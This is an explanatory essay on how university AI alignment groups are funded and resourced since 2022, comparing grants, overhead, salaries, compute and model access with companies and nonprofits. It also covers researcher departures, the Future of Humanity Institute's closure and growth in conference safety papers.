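# Funding and compute for university AI alignment groups since 2022

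## What is compared, and what counts as a shortfall

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. People do alignment research in universities, in the companies that train the most capable models, and in nonprofit research organisations funded mainly by donations. All three recruit from the same pool of researchers, and the universities and nonprofits also apply to many of the same donors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and investment in AI companies rose sharply, people in the field began to argue over whether university groups were short of funding and compute.

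The field's apparent size depends heavily on how one defines it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes everything from filtering abuse images out of training data to preparing society for AI-enabled cyberattacks. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of donors and grants with data to the end of 2024, counts only research on severe risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and disinformation. Even for this narrower field, its estimates of academia's annual contribution range from $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure counts only academics connected with effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's philanthropy, and the high figure adds all other academics. The best guess is $1 million, or $11 million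 for 2023 if a new US National Science Foundation programme is included. Because the high and low estimates differ by a factor of nearly 300, any flat statement that academic safety research is large or small deserves some suspicion.

A university alignment group is a professor or research centre whose main subject is alignment, together with their students and staff. Examples are Jacob Steinhardt's group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. A professor who tests image classifiers on blurred photographs does safety research by some definitions but does not run an alignment group.

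### How a university group pays its way

The university pays the professor. In the United States that salary usually covers nine months of the year, and professors raise their summer pay from grants. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* puts the 2025 median for those nine months at $131,032 for an assistant professor and $203,943 for a full professor. A new professor also gets a start-up package, a one-off sum for hiring the first students and buying equipment. Outside funders sometimes offer these packages too. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety research, listed them among the things it would pay for. (Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025.)

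After the start-up money runs out, the group depends on grants, most of which last one to five years. The professor writes a proposal and waits some months for a decision. If the proposal succeeds, the university receives and administers the money. Coefficient Giving's call describes projects of six months to two years, but in 2021 the funder gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years, according to the *Overview*. An American doctorate takes about five years, so a two-year grant is too short to support even one student to completion, and the professor has to begin the next proposal while the current project is still getting started.

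Much of the money is spent on people. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* gives a median nine-month stipend of about $27,000 for research assistants in 2025–26, though a tenth of departments paid under $15,000 and a tenth paid over $41,000. Outside grants funded about 60 percent of research assistants, while universities paid for nearly all teaching assistants. A student whose grant lapses can therefore often stay on by teaching, but has less time for research. Postdoctoral researchers cost more, at a median of $66,504 for nine months, and for students the funder usually pays tuition and insurance on top of the stipend. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports median external research spending of $10.8 million in departments with 26 to 50 tenure-track professors, or roughly $220,000 to $420,000 per professor.

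Universities also charge overhead for buildings and administration. They negotiate their rates for federal grants with the government, as the American Institute of Physics explains in its science policy news, and rates above 50 percent of the chargeable costs are common. The government has tried to lower these rates, but in January 2026 an appeals court upheld a block on a 15 percent cap at the National Institutes of Health, the federal funder of medical research, according to the American Council on Education's *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates*. Private funders can set their own limits. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities no more than 10 percent of direct costs.

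Overhead rates differ enough to make a direct comparison of grant totals misleading. Suppose a student costs $60,000 a year in direct costs. The funder pays $93,000 for that student at a federal overhead rate of 55 percent, but $66,000 under a 10 percent cap. A million dollars then buys about eleven student-years at the federal rate and fifteen under the cap. The real gap is somewhat smaller because federal rules exempt tuition and some equipment from overhead. Under the cap, the university has to cover the rest of its running costs from other sources.

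Computing is the other big expense. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Researchers measure use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a week use 1,344. Some universities buy their own GPUs. The University of Texas at Austin announced a purchase of 600 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, and Princeton announced a purchase of 300, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). A group can also use a grant to rent GPUs by the hour, or borrow time on a public machine. The British government's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, at Cambridge and Bristol, and a budget of £250 million (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, 2026). Occasionally a company donates computing time. In October 2026, Nvidia promised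 $250 million of computing over five years to safety research in the UK (Carrillo, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, 2026). Computing time is not quite equivalent to money, because a group cannot use it to pay students.

Nonprofits can get general operating support, which university groups seldom receive. The Hewlett Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* (2019) defines it as flexible money that an organisation can use anywhere, and Hewlett's overhead rules do not apply to it. The *Overview* records that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, $4.0 million of general support in April 2023. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered general support to existing research organisations only if they were non-academic. The closest equivalent for a professor is an unrestricted gift, which is usually exempt from overhead and has no end date.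 However, a nonprofit that loses its donors loses all its staff, including the director, whereas a professor who loses outside funding still has a salary.

An alignment team inside a company gets its resources from managers rather than outside funders, and it competes with other uses of the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a company divides one stock of computing among research on new capabilities, safety research and paying customers. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much goes to safety. The *Overview* multiplied the estimated size of each safety team by its median salary, then doubled the product to cover other costs. It estimated a combined $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture. That is probably too low even for its own date, because the doubling was based on nonprofits,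 which spend far less on computing than these companies do. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic has 164 employees.

### What a group can see of a model

Which models a group can study, and how closely, depends on more than money. Anyone can download, inspect and modify the learned parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A researcher with the weights and enough GPUs can also observe the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and gradients (which show how a small change to a weight would change the output). Weights, activations and gradients together make up the model's internals.

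*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws the standard distinction between black-box and white-box access. With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also includes the model's internals, which allows stronger attacks on the model, closer interpretation and further training. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer trained and deployed the system. White-box access does not normally include the training data (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Some forms of access fall between black-box and white-box, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words.

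A university group can do white-box work on open-weight models but, unless a company makes an exception, only black-box work on the closed models at the frontier. How much this limits the research depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A grant can pay for more queries to a closed model but not for its weights, so even a well-funded group could lack access it needs.

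### Four things "short" can mean

People who say university alignment groups are short of resources may mean that the groups have less than companies, less than nonprofits, less than they had before, or less than their research needs. Any of these can be true without the others, and much of the disagreement seems to come from people switching between them.

University alignment groups clearly have less money and compute than companies. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) notes that companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford's 2026 AI Index tracked for 2025. The gap in ordinary pay is narrower than some comparisons suggest. Stanford HAI compared an average professor's $113,000 with $335,000 for a research scientist at a company such as Meta, a ratio of nearly three to one. Using the Computing Research Association's 2025 median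 for full professors instead lowers the ratio to about 1.6, and those professors can add summer pay. But these figures don't show the highest offers. A New York University professor told Fortune (2025) that companies were "offering millions of dollars for full-time commitment". I would not expect any university to match that. University chemists also have less than drug companies, but people don't conclude from this that academic chemistry is starved of funds.

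The comparison with nonprofits is closer, because university groups and nonprofits sometimes apply to the same funder for similar work. But it is easy to get wrong, because a university grant may leave out the professor's salary, which the university pays anyway, while a nonprofit's grant has to cover its director's salary, rent and accounting.

A group's own accounts would show whether it has less than it had before, but few groups publish them. Whole departments do report their spending. The Computing Research Association followed 57 American computing departments and found that their median external research spending rose from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10.0 million in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. The richest departments drove the latest jump, and the figures cover all of computing, so an alignment group could have shrunk inside a department that grew.

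Need is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on the question a group wants to answer. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a National Science Foundation workshop report, estimates that adapting or running an existing model typically takes four to eight H100s and that few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Surveys such as *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) ask academics what compute they have and how satisfied they are with it. But researchers choose questions that suit the hardware they have, so a professor who gave up on large experiments years ago may report no shortage.

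A university group's budget can grow while the group falls further behind other organizations. Suppose that in 2022 a university group spends $500,000 a year, a nonprofit $1 million, and a company's alignment team $10 million. Four years later, they spend $1 million, $4 million and $100 million. The group has doubled its budget, but it has gone from half the nonprofit's spending to a quarter, and from a twentieth of the company's to a hundredth. Whether the group has enough money is a separate question that depends on the compute its research requires. At $2 per GPU-hour, it can afford to run eight GPUs all year for about $140,000, but 500 GPUs for a single month would cost $720,000 and leave little for students.

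People interpret the same record in three ways. Some think university groups fell behind as companies pulled ahead in pay and computing and drew away professors and students. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, fears this drain will deprive society of the expertise to govern what those companies build. Others think academic safety work grew many times over, as the rise in published papers suggests, and that people who see a shortfall are mistaking a widening gap for a decline. Still others think the money did more good outside universities, so funders were sensible to give universities a small share.

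## The case that university groups fell behind

People who think university groups fell behind usually start from AI research as a whole. In its 2024 brief, Stanford HAI describes gaps in funding, compute and talent, and concludes that "no university in the world can build a frontier AI system" to match a company's. Companies worldwide invested more than $340 billion in AI in 2021, while US government agencies put $1.5 billion into academic AI research. That ratio of more than 225 to 1 overstates the gap somewhat, since it compares companies worldwide with one country's government. But Stanford HAI also estimates that companies have over 1,000 times as much compute as universities, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of comparison.

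Neil Thompson, an MIT research scientist, reached a similar view in a 2023 paper in *Science* with Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed. "You might worry that academics would get priced out," he told MIT Sloan, and he said the research showed this happening. People who agree with him argue that AI differs from chemistry. In drug research, companies have paid for roughly half the work in recent decades, with governments and nonprofits paying for the rest, and universities can leave the expensive later stages to industry. In AI, a large model is often both the product and what basic researchers want to study, so universities have no cheap early stage to specialise in.

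Most alignment research doesn't require building a frontier model, however, so the argument needs a reason why safety work in particular should happen at universities. One reason is independence. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023) that independent experts "can speak truth to power" in a way that people with commercial interests can't. She also worried that technology companies were funding more and more academic work on AI ethics, so working at a university doesn't guarantee independence. In the same article, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, argued that only universities bring together the psychologists, lawyers and social scientists needed to understand AI's effects.

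Nonprofits can also be independent of AI companies, but they rarely award doctorates, so training is a stronger argument for university groups than independence is. Stanford HAI warns that universities will stop being a training ground for scientists if students can learn how powerful systems work only by joining a company.

### From pay to research questions

The argument is that companies draw researchers out of universities with pay and compute, so the remaining professors train fewer students and companies end up choosing what the field studies.

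The evidence on pay is good. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census records of their jobs and earnings. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the earnings needed to be in the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The earnings of researchers who left academia for good rose by 63 percent relative to those of similar researchers who moved between academic jobs. This is probably a better guide to what an ordinary professor gives up by staying, because few people earn as much as the top 1 percent.

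Compute matters as well, and a pay rise wouldn't make up for a lack of it. The Chinese journalist 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, relays a July 2026 report by The Information that quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez. Gonzalez said that if he had a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who had little equipment.

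A professor who supervises six doctoral students at a time, each for five years, produces about twelve new researchers in a decade, a few of whom go on to supervise students of their own. When the professor leaves, the current students can often finish with someone else, but the group stops recruiting, so the loss grows over time. Gonzalez described a healthier pattern in which professors spend time in industry and bring back what they learned, but he expects most of his colleagues now on leave to stay in industry. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, cites census-based findings that support him. About 70 percent of the researchers who moved to companies were still at companies five years later. Researchers under 40, who have the most years of supervision ahead of them, were about six times as likely to leave as older ones.

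Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained many more patents. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, so universities tend to lose people just after they have shown promise. The study estimates that these moves reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year. That loss is noticeable but limited, since the largest AI conferences now accept several thousand papers each.

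The claim that companies set the questions has weaker support. In the census-linked data, industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) examined about 9,000 papers with published code from four areas of AI. Purely academic papers still dominated, and they differed clearly from those with industry authors. But teams that mixed academics with company researchers leaned towards industry's questions and working habits, and their papers and code were more successful. So companies may steer academic research mainly through collaboration, which attracts professors partly because it brings recognition and resources.

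None of these studies separates alignment from the rest of AI, and their data on researchers' careers mostly end between 2019 and 2021. They show that the drain was well under way before ChatGPT, but not whether it got worse afterwards.

### Where new PhDs went

More recent figures on new graduates make the case less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the Computing Research Association's annual survey to count the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada.

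| Year | Went to companies | Went to universities | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 48% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The shares leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation. Including them lowers the 2024 figure to 63 percent.

Until 2022 the numbers fit the brain-drain story well. After that, companies kept hiring about 280 new PhDs a year, while the number going to universities nearly doubled. The 2020 figure of "nearly 70 percent" is therefore out of date as the latest stage of a steady rise. Stanford HAI says the change challenges the idea of an exodus from academia, which differs noticeably from the message of its 2024 brief.

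The count is only a partial rebuttal, though, because it covers people starting their careers, while the supervision argument depends mostly on people who already run groups. It also doesn't separate professorships from temporary postdoctoral jobs. A university that gains two postdocs and loses a professor has more researchers but fewer people who can take on doctoral students. The growth has also lasted only two years, compared with a decade of decline.

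### What happened to the alignment professors

Several of the best-known professors in academic alignment have shifted much of their work elsewhere, and the field is small enough that a few such moves can matter more than the averages.

Sam Bowman started an alignment research group at New York University in 2022, then took leave to join Anthropic, where he came to lead alignment research. Roger Grosse joined Anthropic's alignment team while keeping his professorship at the University of Toronto. Anca Dragan of Berkeley went to Google DeepMind to lead safety work. According to 爱范儿, she wanted the data, compute and budget that safety research on frontier models requires. In 2024, Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

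David Krueger is a less clear case. He left Cambridge for the University of Montreal, so he stayed in academia. He later founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to alert the public to the risks of AI, and now divides his attention between it and the university.

These professors mostly kept their university titles, so a list of faculty would miss much of the change. Leave can be awkward for a department, which may have to hold the post open while the professor takes on few or no new students. But a professor who also works at a company can sometimes get students access to people and models they would not otherwise have.

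The departures continued in July 2026, when Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, according to 张. Both work on making AI systems trustworthy, which is safety research under a broad definition, but they are not clear examples of alignment professors. The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies in a rough count reported by 爱范儿. Most of them presumably work on something other than safety.

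Not every such move takes someone away from academic safety research. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician, announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Toronto's mathematics department lost him, but he was new to AI safety, and it is far from clear that a university alignment group could have recruited him.

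Universities have also opened new groups. Vincent Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon in 2022 and directs a laboratory there on cooperation among AI systems. Peter Henderson started a group at Princeton in 2024 that works on AI safety and law. Maksym Andriushchenko began leading an AI safety and alignment group in Tübingen, Germany, in 2025. With Krueger's move to Montreal, that makes four arrivals, compared with four professors who took on major roles outside universities (Bowman, Grosse, Dragan and Steinhardt). Both lists are incomplete, and a different choice of names could easily make either one longer than the other. They suggest that universities lost much of the time of some very experienced supervisors, but they don't establish that the number of alignment groups fell.

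### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed on 16 April 2024, is probably the most famous loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its researchers were among the first academics to take risks from advanced AI seriously. The record points to a dispute with the university's administration as the cause of the closure, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that universities couldn't find money for this kind of work.

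In its closing statement, the institute described growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. According to the statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, wrote in his final report on it that its fast and flexible way of working fitted badly with the faculty's rules. He recalled that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

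Donors had been willing to pay. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13 million over three years, with much of the money conditional on new hires. A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an organisation with that kind of grant. Oxford also had money for philosophers who study AI. Véliz's institute there, the Institute for Ethics in AI, exists because of a £150 million donation in 2019, as Times Higher Education reported.

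Most of this account comes from the institute's side. Oxford said little in public except that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Some observers also point to the January 2023 controversy over a racist email Bostrom wrote in the 1990s. That may have affected the final decision, but it can't explain a freeze that began in 2020. The institute presumably ran short of money towards the end because the freeze stopped it from raising more, and a larger offer from a donor would not have lifted the freeze.

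The closure is also a poor measure of alignment research, because much of the institute's work was in philosophy, forecasting and policy. Its AI governance group had already left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

### Could universities hire people who leave the companies?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, tried to reverse the flow of talent into AI companies. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he told researchers that safety efforts inside the companies were not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He acknowledged that staff there have far more information and resources than outsiders do, but still asked those who put safety first to leave.

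Bengio's letter pointed them to LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had raised about $30 million and employed about 15 people at its launch, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). By the time of the letter, the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. "What we and others like us lack is time, and people like you," Bengio wrote. Even a tenured professor with his reputation set up a separate organisation for his largest safety project, which suggests that a university department was not the easiest place to run it. LawZero gave a different reason at launch, saying that a nonprofit would be insulated from market and government pressures.

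Shortly before the letter appeared, Joe Benton made the kind of move that Bengio was asking for. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. His reason was that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. This is only one person's choice, but it shows that researchers who leave a company don't always return to a university.

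A university could hire a few company researchers without much trouble. A professorship is harder to offer than a research post, because professors also teach and departments judge them heavily on their publications. Company researchers are at a disadvantage if they have published little since leaving academia. Student numbers also affect how many posts a department can justify, and computer science enrolment at American four-year universities fell 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

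Grant-funded research posts avoid the teaching problem, but the cost rises quickly. Hiring ten former company researchers at $200,000 each, a large pay cut for many of them, would cost a university $2 million a year before benefits, overhead or compute. That is about as much outside research money as five to nine computing professors typically spend between them, based on the Computing Research Association's figures. At the same salary, LawZero's $200 million would pay a hundred people for ten years if it spent the money only on salaries.

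American universities would also be recruiting at a bad time. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that, after cuts to federal research money, foreign universities are attracting scientists from the United States by promising stable funding and academic freedom. A safety researcher who wanted to leave a company for academia might do better abroad.

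## The case that academic safety work grew

In 2022, three leading machine learning conferences accepted a total of 48 AI safety papers. In 2026, two of those conferences accepted 999 between them. This growth is evidence against the view that companies pushed universities out of safety research.

The three conferences are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and these three accept only 20 to 30 percent of submissions. The figures come from a 2026 count in which a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper into one of four classes: safety (meaning risks from highly capable or misaligned systems), reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general work on AI. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety.

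| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2026 the number of safety papers rose almost 21-fold, while the total number of accepted papers rose 2.4-fold. If safety had only kept its 2022 share, there would have been about 115 safety papers in 2026. Conference growth therefore explains a small part of the increase, and the rest comes from safety's share rising nearly ninefold.

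This comparison understates the growth in both total papers and safety papers because it covers three conferences in 2022 but only two in 2026. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives the number of accepted papers for each conference. ICLR and ICML together accepted 2,327 papers in 2022, and that total grew about fivefold by 2026. The three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, which suggests that ICLR and ICML had about 22 in 2022. On that basis, their number of safety papers grew roughly 45-fold. The share of papers that are about safety is the better figure to quote, because leaving out one conference hardly changes it.

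The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 101 to 370. Silva's count, which covers ten conferences, rose from 160 to 580 in the same year. From 2020 to 2025, it rose from 34 papers (0.5 percent) to 1,282 (6.4 percent). The two counts aren't fully independent, since they cover some of the same conferences and both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to read titles and abstracts. But Silva also ran samples through a model from a different family. Its classifications matched the first model's for 98 percent of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics research, and for 85 percent on whether that concern was central. Errors on that scale could change the totals somewhat, but they couldn't produce a 38-fold increase.

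### Who wrote the extra papers

The people behind the three-conference count also searched the full texts for signs of the organised safety field. They had a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and looked for these names among the authors' affiliations and in the acknowledgments. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. (The total is 954 rather than 999 because they couldn't retrieve 45 of the texts.)

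Papers linked to the organised field grew from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while papers without any link to it grew from 4 to 804. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations and donors usually associated with AI safety. The search misses about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would still leave the linked share below a fifth in 2026. The 2019 share means little by itself because it is based on only nine papers. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgments of only 120 papers across all the years.

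The list doesn't separate universities from industry, so this doesn't show that universities overtook industry. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers, led the most papers of any listed organisation, with 48. Mila, a Montreal institute to which many university professors belong, came second with 46. A doctoral student who did a project at MATS and thanked the programme in the acknowledgments would count as part of the organised field, even if a university paid the student's stipend for the rest of the year. Some of the unlinked papers presumably came from companies that aren't thought of as safety organisations.

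Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of about 2,300 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even with no overlap, that is 232 papers, so roughly nine in ten had no detected author from any of the three companies. Authors from other companies are harder to rule out. Among AI preprints from 2024 with identifiable affiliations, 64 percent had only academic authors, 27 percent had both academic and company authors, and 8 percent had only company authors. If safety papers follow the same pattern, university researchers wrote most of them without company co-authors and helped write most of the rest.

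*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Because many papers have authors from several institutions, it also divided the credit for each paper, so that if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. Counted this way, the universities had 438 papers and the companies 255, or about 73 for each university and 51 for each company.

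That is a fairly narrow lead for universities, and other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than that of any of the six universities. Companies also devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, 16 percent compared with 12 percent. But the sample includes only these six universities, so it doesn't measure the output of academia as a whole. The definition of safety is also wide, covering privacy and bias.

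There is some evidence that universities matter more than citations suggest. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship on 200 papers that people in the field regard as essential. The three big companies each produced more of these papers than any other institution, but they worked mostly among themselves. Elite universities were at the centre of the network, along with a small group of researchers who had moved between sectors. A commenter suggested that fellowship programmes might partly explain the universities' central position, because they borrow mentors from other institutions. The students replied that fellows might also list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, and said they would check how common this was. They chose the 200 papers by hand, so a different selection might give a different centre.

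### What counts as safety research

These figures are based on very different definitions of safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses the widest. ETO trained a model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and counted about 45,000 in English between 2018 and 2023. That is about twenty times as many as Silva found over six years, partly because ETO searched the whole research literature rather than ten conferences.

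In ETO's data, safety research grew by 312 percent from 2018 to 2023 but still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The conference counts show much faster growth because they start from a much smaller field. Work on robustness and security was already well established in 2018, so including it raises the total and lowers the growth rate.

Including ethics papers has the same effect in Silva's figures. The number of safety papers alone grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. With research on ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and accountability, the total grew about sevenfold, from 352 papers to 2,495. The broader definition therefore gives a larger field but slower growth.

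ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, break the growth down by country. Articles with an American author rose by 66 percent over those five years (only about 11 percent a year), compared with 365 percent for China and 1,481 percent for India. Most of the professors whose departures people worry about worked in North America, so the worldwide total may not reflect their situation well. Universities and public institutes dominate the list of most productive organisations, and only two of the top ten are companies. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588.

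In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) defined safety more narrowly than ETO but more broadly than Silva. They searched papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. Silva found 2,182 safety papers at a similar set of conferences, despite including the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller didn't have. Silva says this count is lower mainly because Roytburg and Miller counted robustness and explainability as safety.

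The choice of definition is also political. Silva used the narrow definition because it matches the safety policies of leading AI companies, then criticised it for leaving out harms that people already suffer. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. In Silva's view, research showing that a toxicity filter works badly for speakers of African American English is about safety, although most of the field would classify it as fairness research. The definition also affects how universities compare with companies. Strauss and colleagues found that almost all the attention to ethics and bias research now comes from academics, so universities look stronger if that research counts as safety.

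Others would sort papers by motive. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* is a catalogue of research on making transformative AI safe, and after it was published, people argued about what it should include. One suggestion was to exclude good work that would have been done even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. A critic replied that this would exclude most of the catalogue's papers from Google DeepMind and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and that judging by motive might favour well-known safety organisations. The rule would be especially hard to apply to university research, because academics can have several reasons for writing a paper, and titles and abstracts rarely reveal them.

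### Counting people instead of papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. While this headcount doubled, safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold. If both figures are right, people outside the headcount must have written most of the new papers.

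McAleese's table lists about sixteen active university groups, including Steinhardt's group at Berkeley (9 people), the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT (10), David Bau's interpretability group (12) and the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20). The university groups together have about 130 people, a little over a fifth of the total headcount. By comparison, the table lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

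Those company figures are almost certainly too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese said he had guessed intuitively after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The university figures are also flawed, since the table still places David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which he had left for Montreal, and omits Mila. A third commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions always raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

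The table is even less useful for measuring growth at universities. It assigns each organisation its present size for every year since it was founded, so all the measured growth comes from new organisations, and a group that went from three people to twelve would show none. About 240 of the people in the table work at places founded in 2023 or later, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). Of these places, only Shi Feng's three-person group at George Washington University is clearly a university research group. This suggests that new institutions mostly formed outside universities, but the table can't show whether the older university groups grew.

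Roytburg and Miller offer a way to reconcile the small headcount with the large number of papers. Of the 9,634 authors they found whose papers were purely about safety, only 1,233 had more than one paper in the collection, and the other 87 percent had one. Many of those were probably students who did a single project, or researchers from neighbouring areas who contributed to one paper and moved on. A professor who leads an alignment group for ten years and a master's student who helps with one experiment each count as one author.

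### Does ordinary AI research help with alignment?

The papers from outside the organised field matter only if they help make advanced AI safe. Well before ChatGPT, people in the field were arguing about whether such work helps. A rough calculation from 2020 suggested that academics who weren't trying to work on alignment might be contributing about as much to it as the dedicated safety community.

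The calculation starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates what fraction of their work is relevant to the long-term problem of controlling very advanced systems:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research aimed at new capabilities, and S is the share aimed at making present systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with present safety, and SL is the fraction of present safety work that carries over to advanced systems. The first term therefore covers capabilities research that happens to help, and the second covers ordinary safety research. The calculation counts each unit of this work as 80 percent less useful than work aimed directly at the problem.

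As an illustration, if there are 90,000 academics, C is 90 percent, CS is 5 percent, S is 3 percent and SL is 10 percent, the relevant share is 0.75 percent, or 675 people. After the 80 percent discount, they count as 135 dedicated researchers. A review of the dedicated field's work in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers, so the two contributions would be similar in size.

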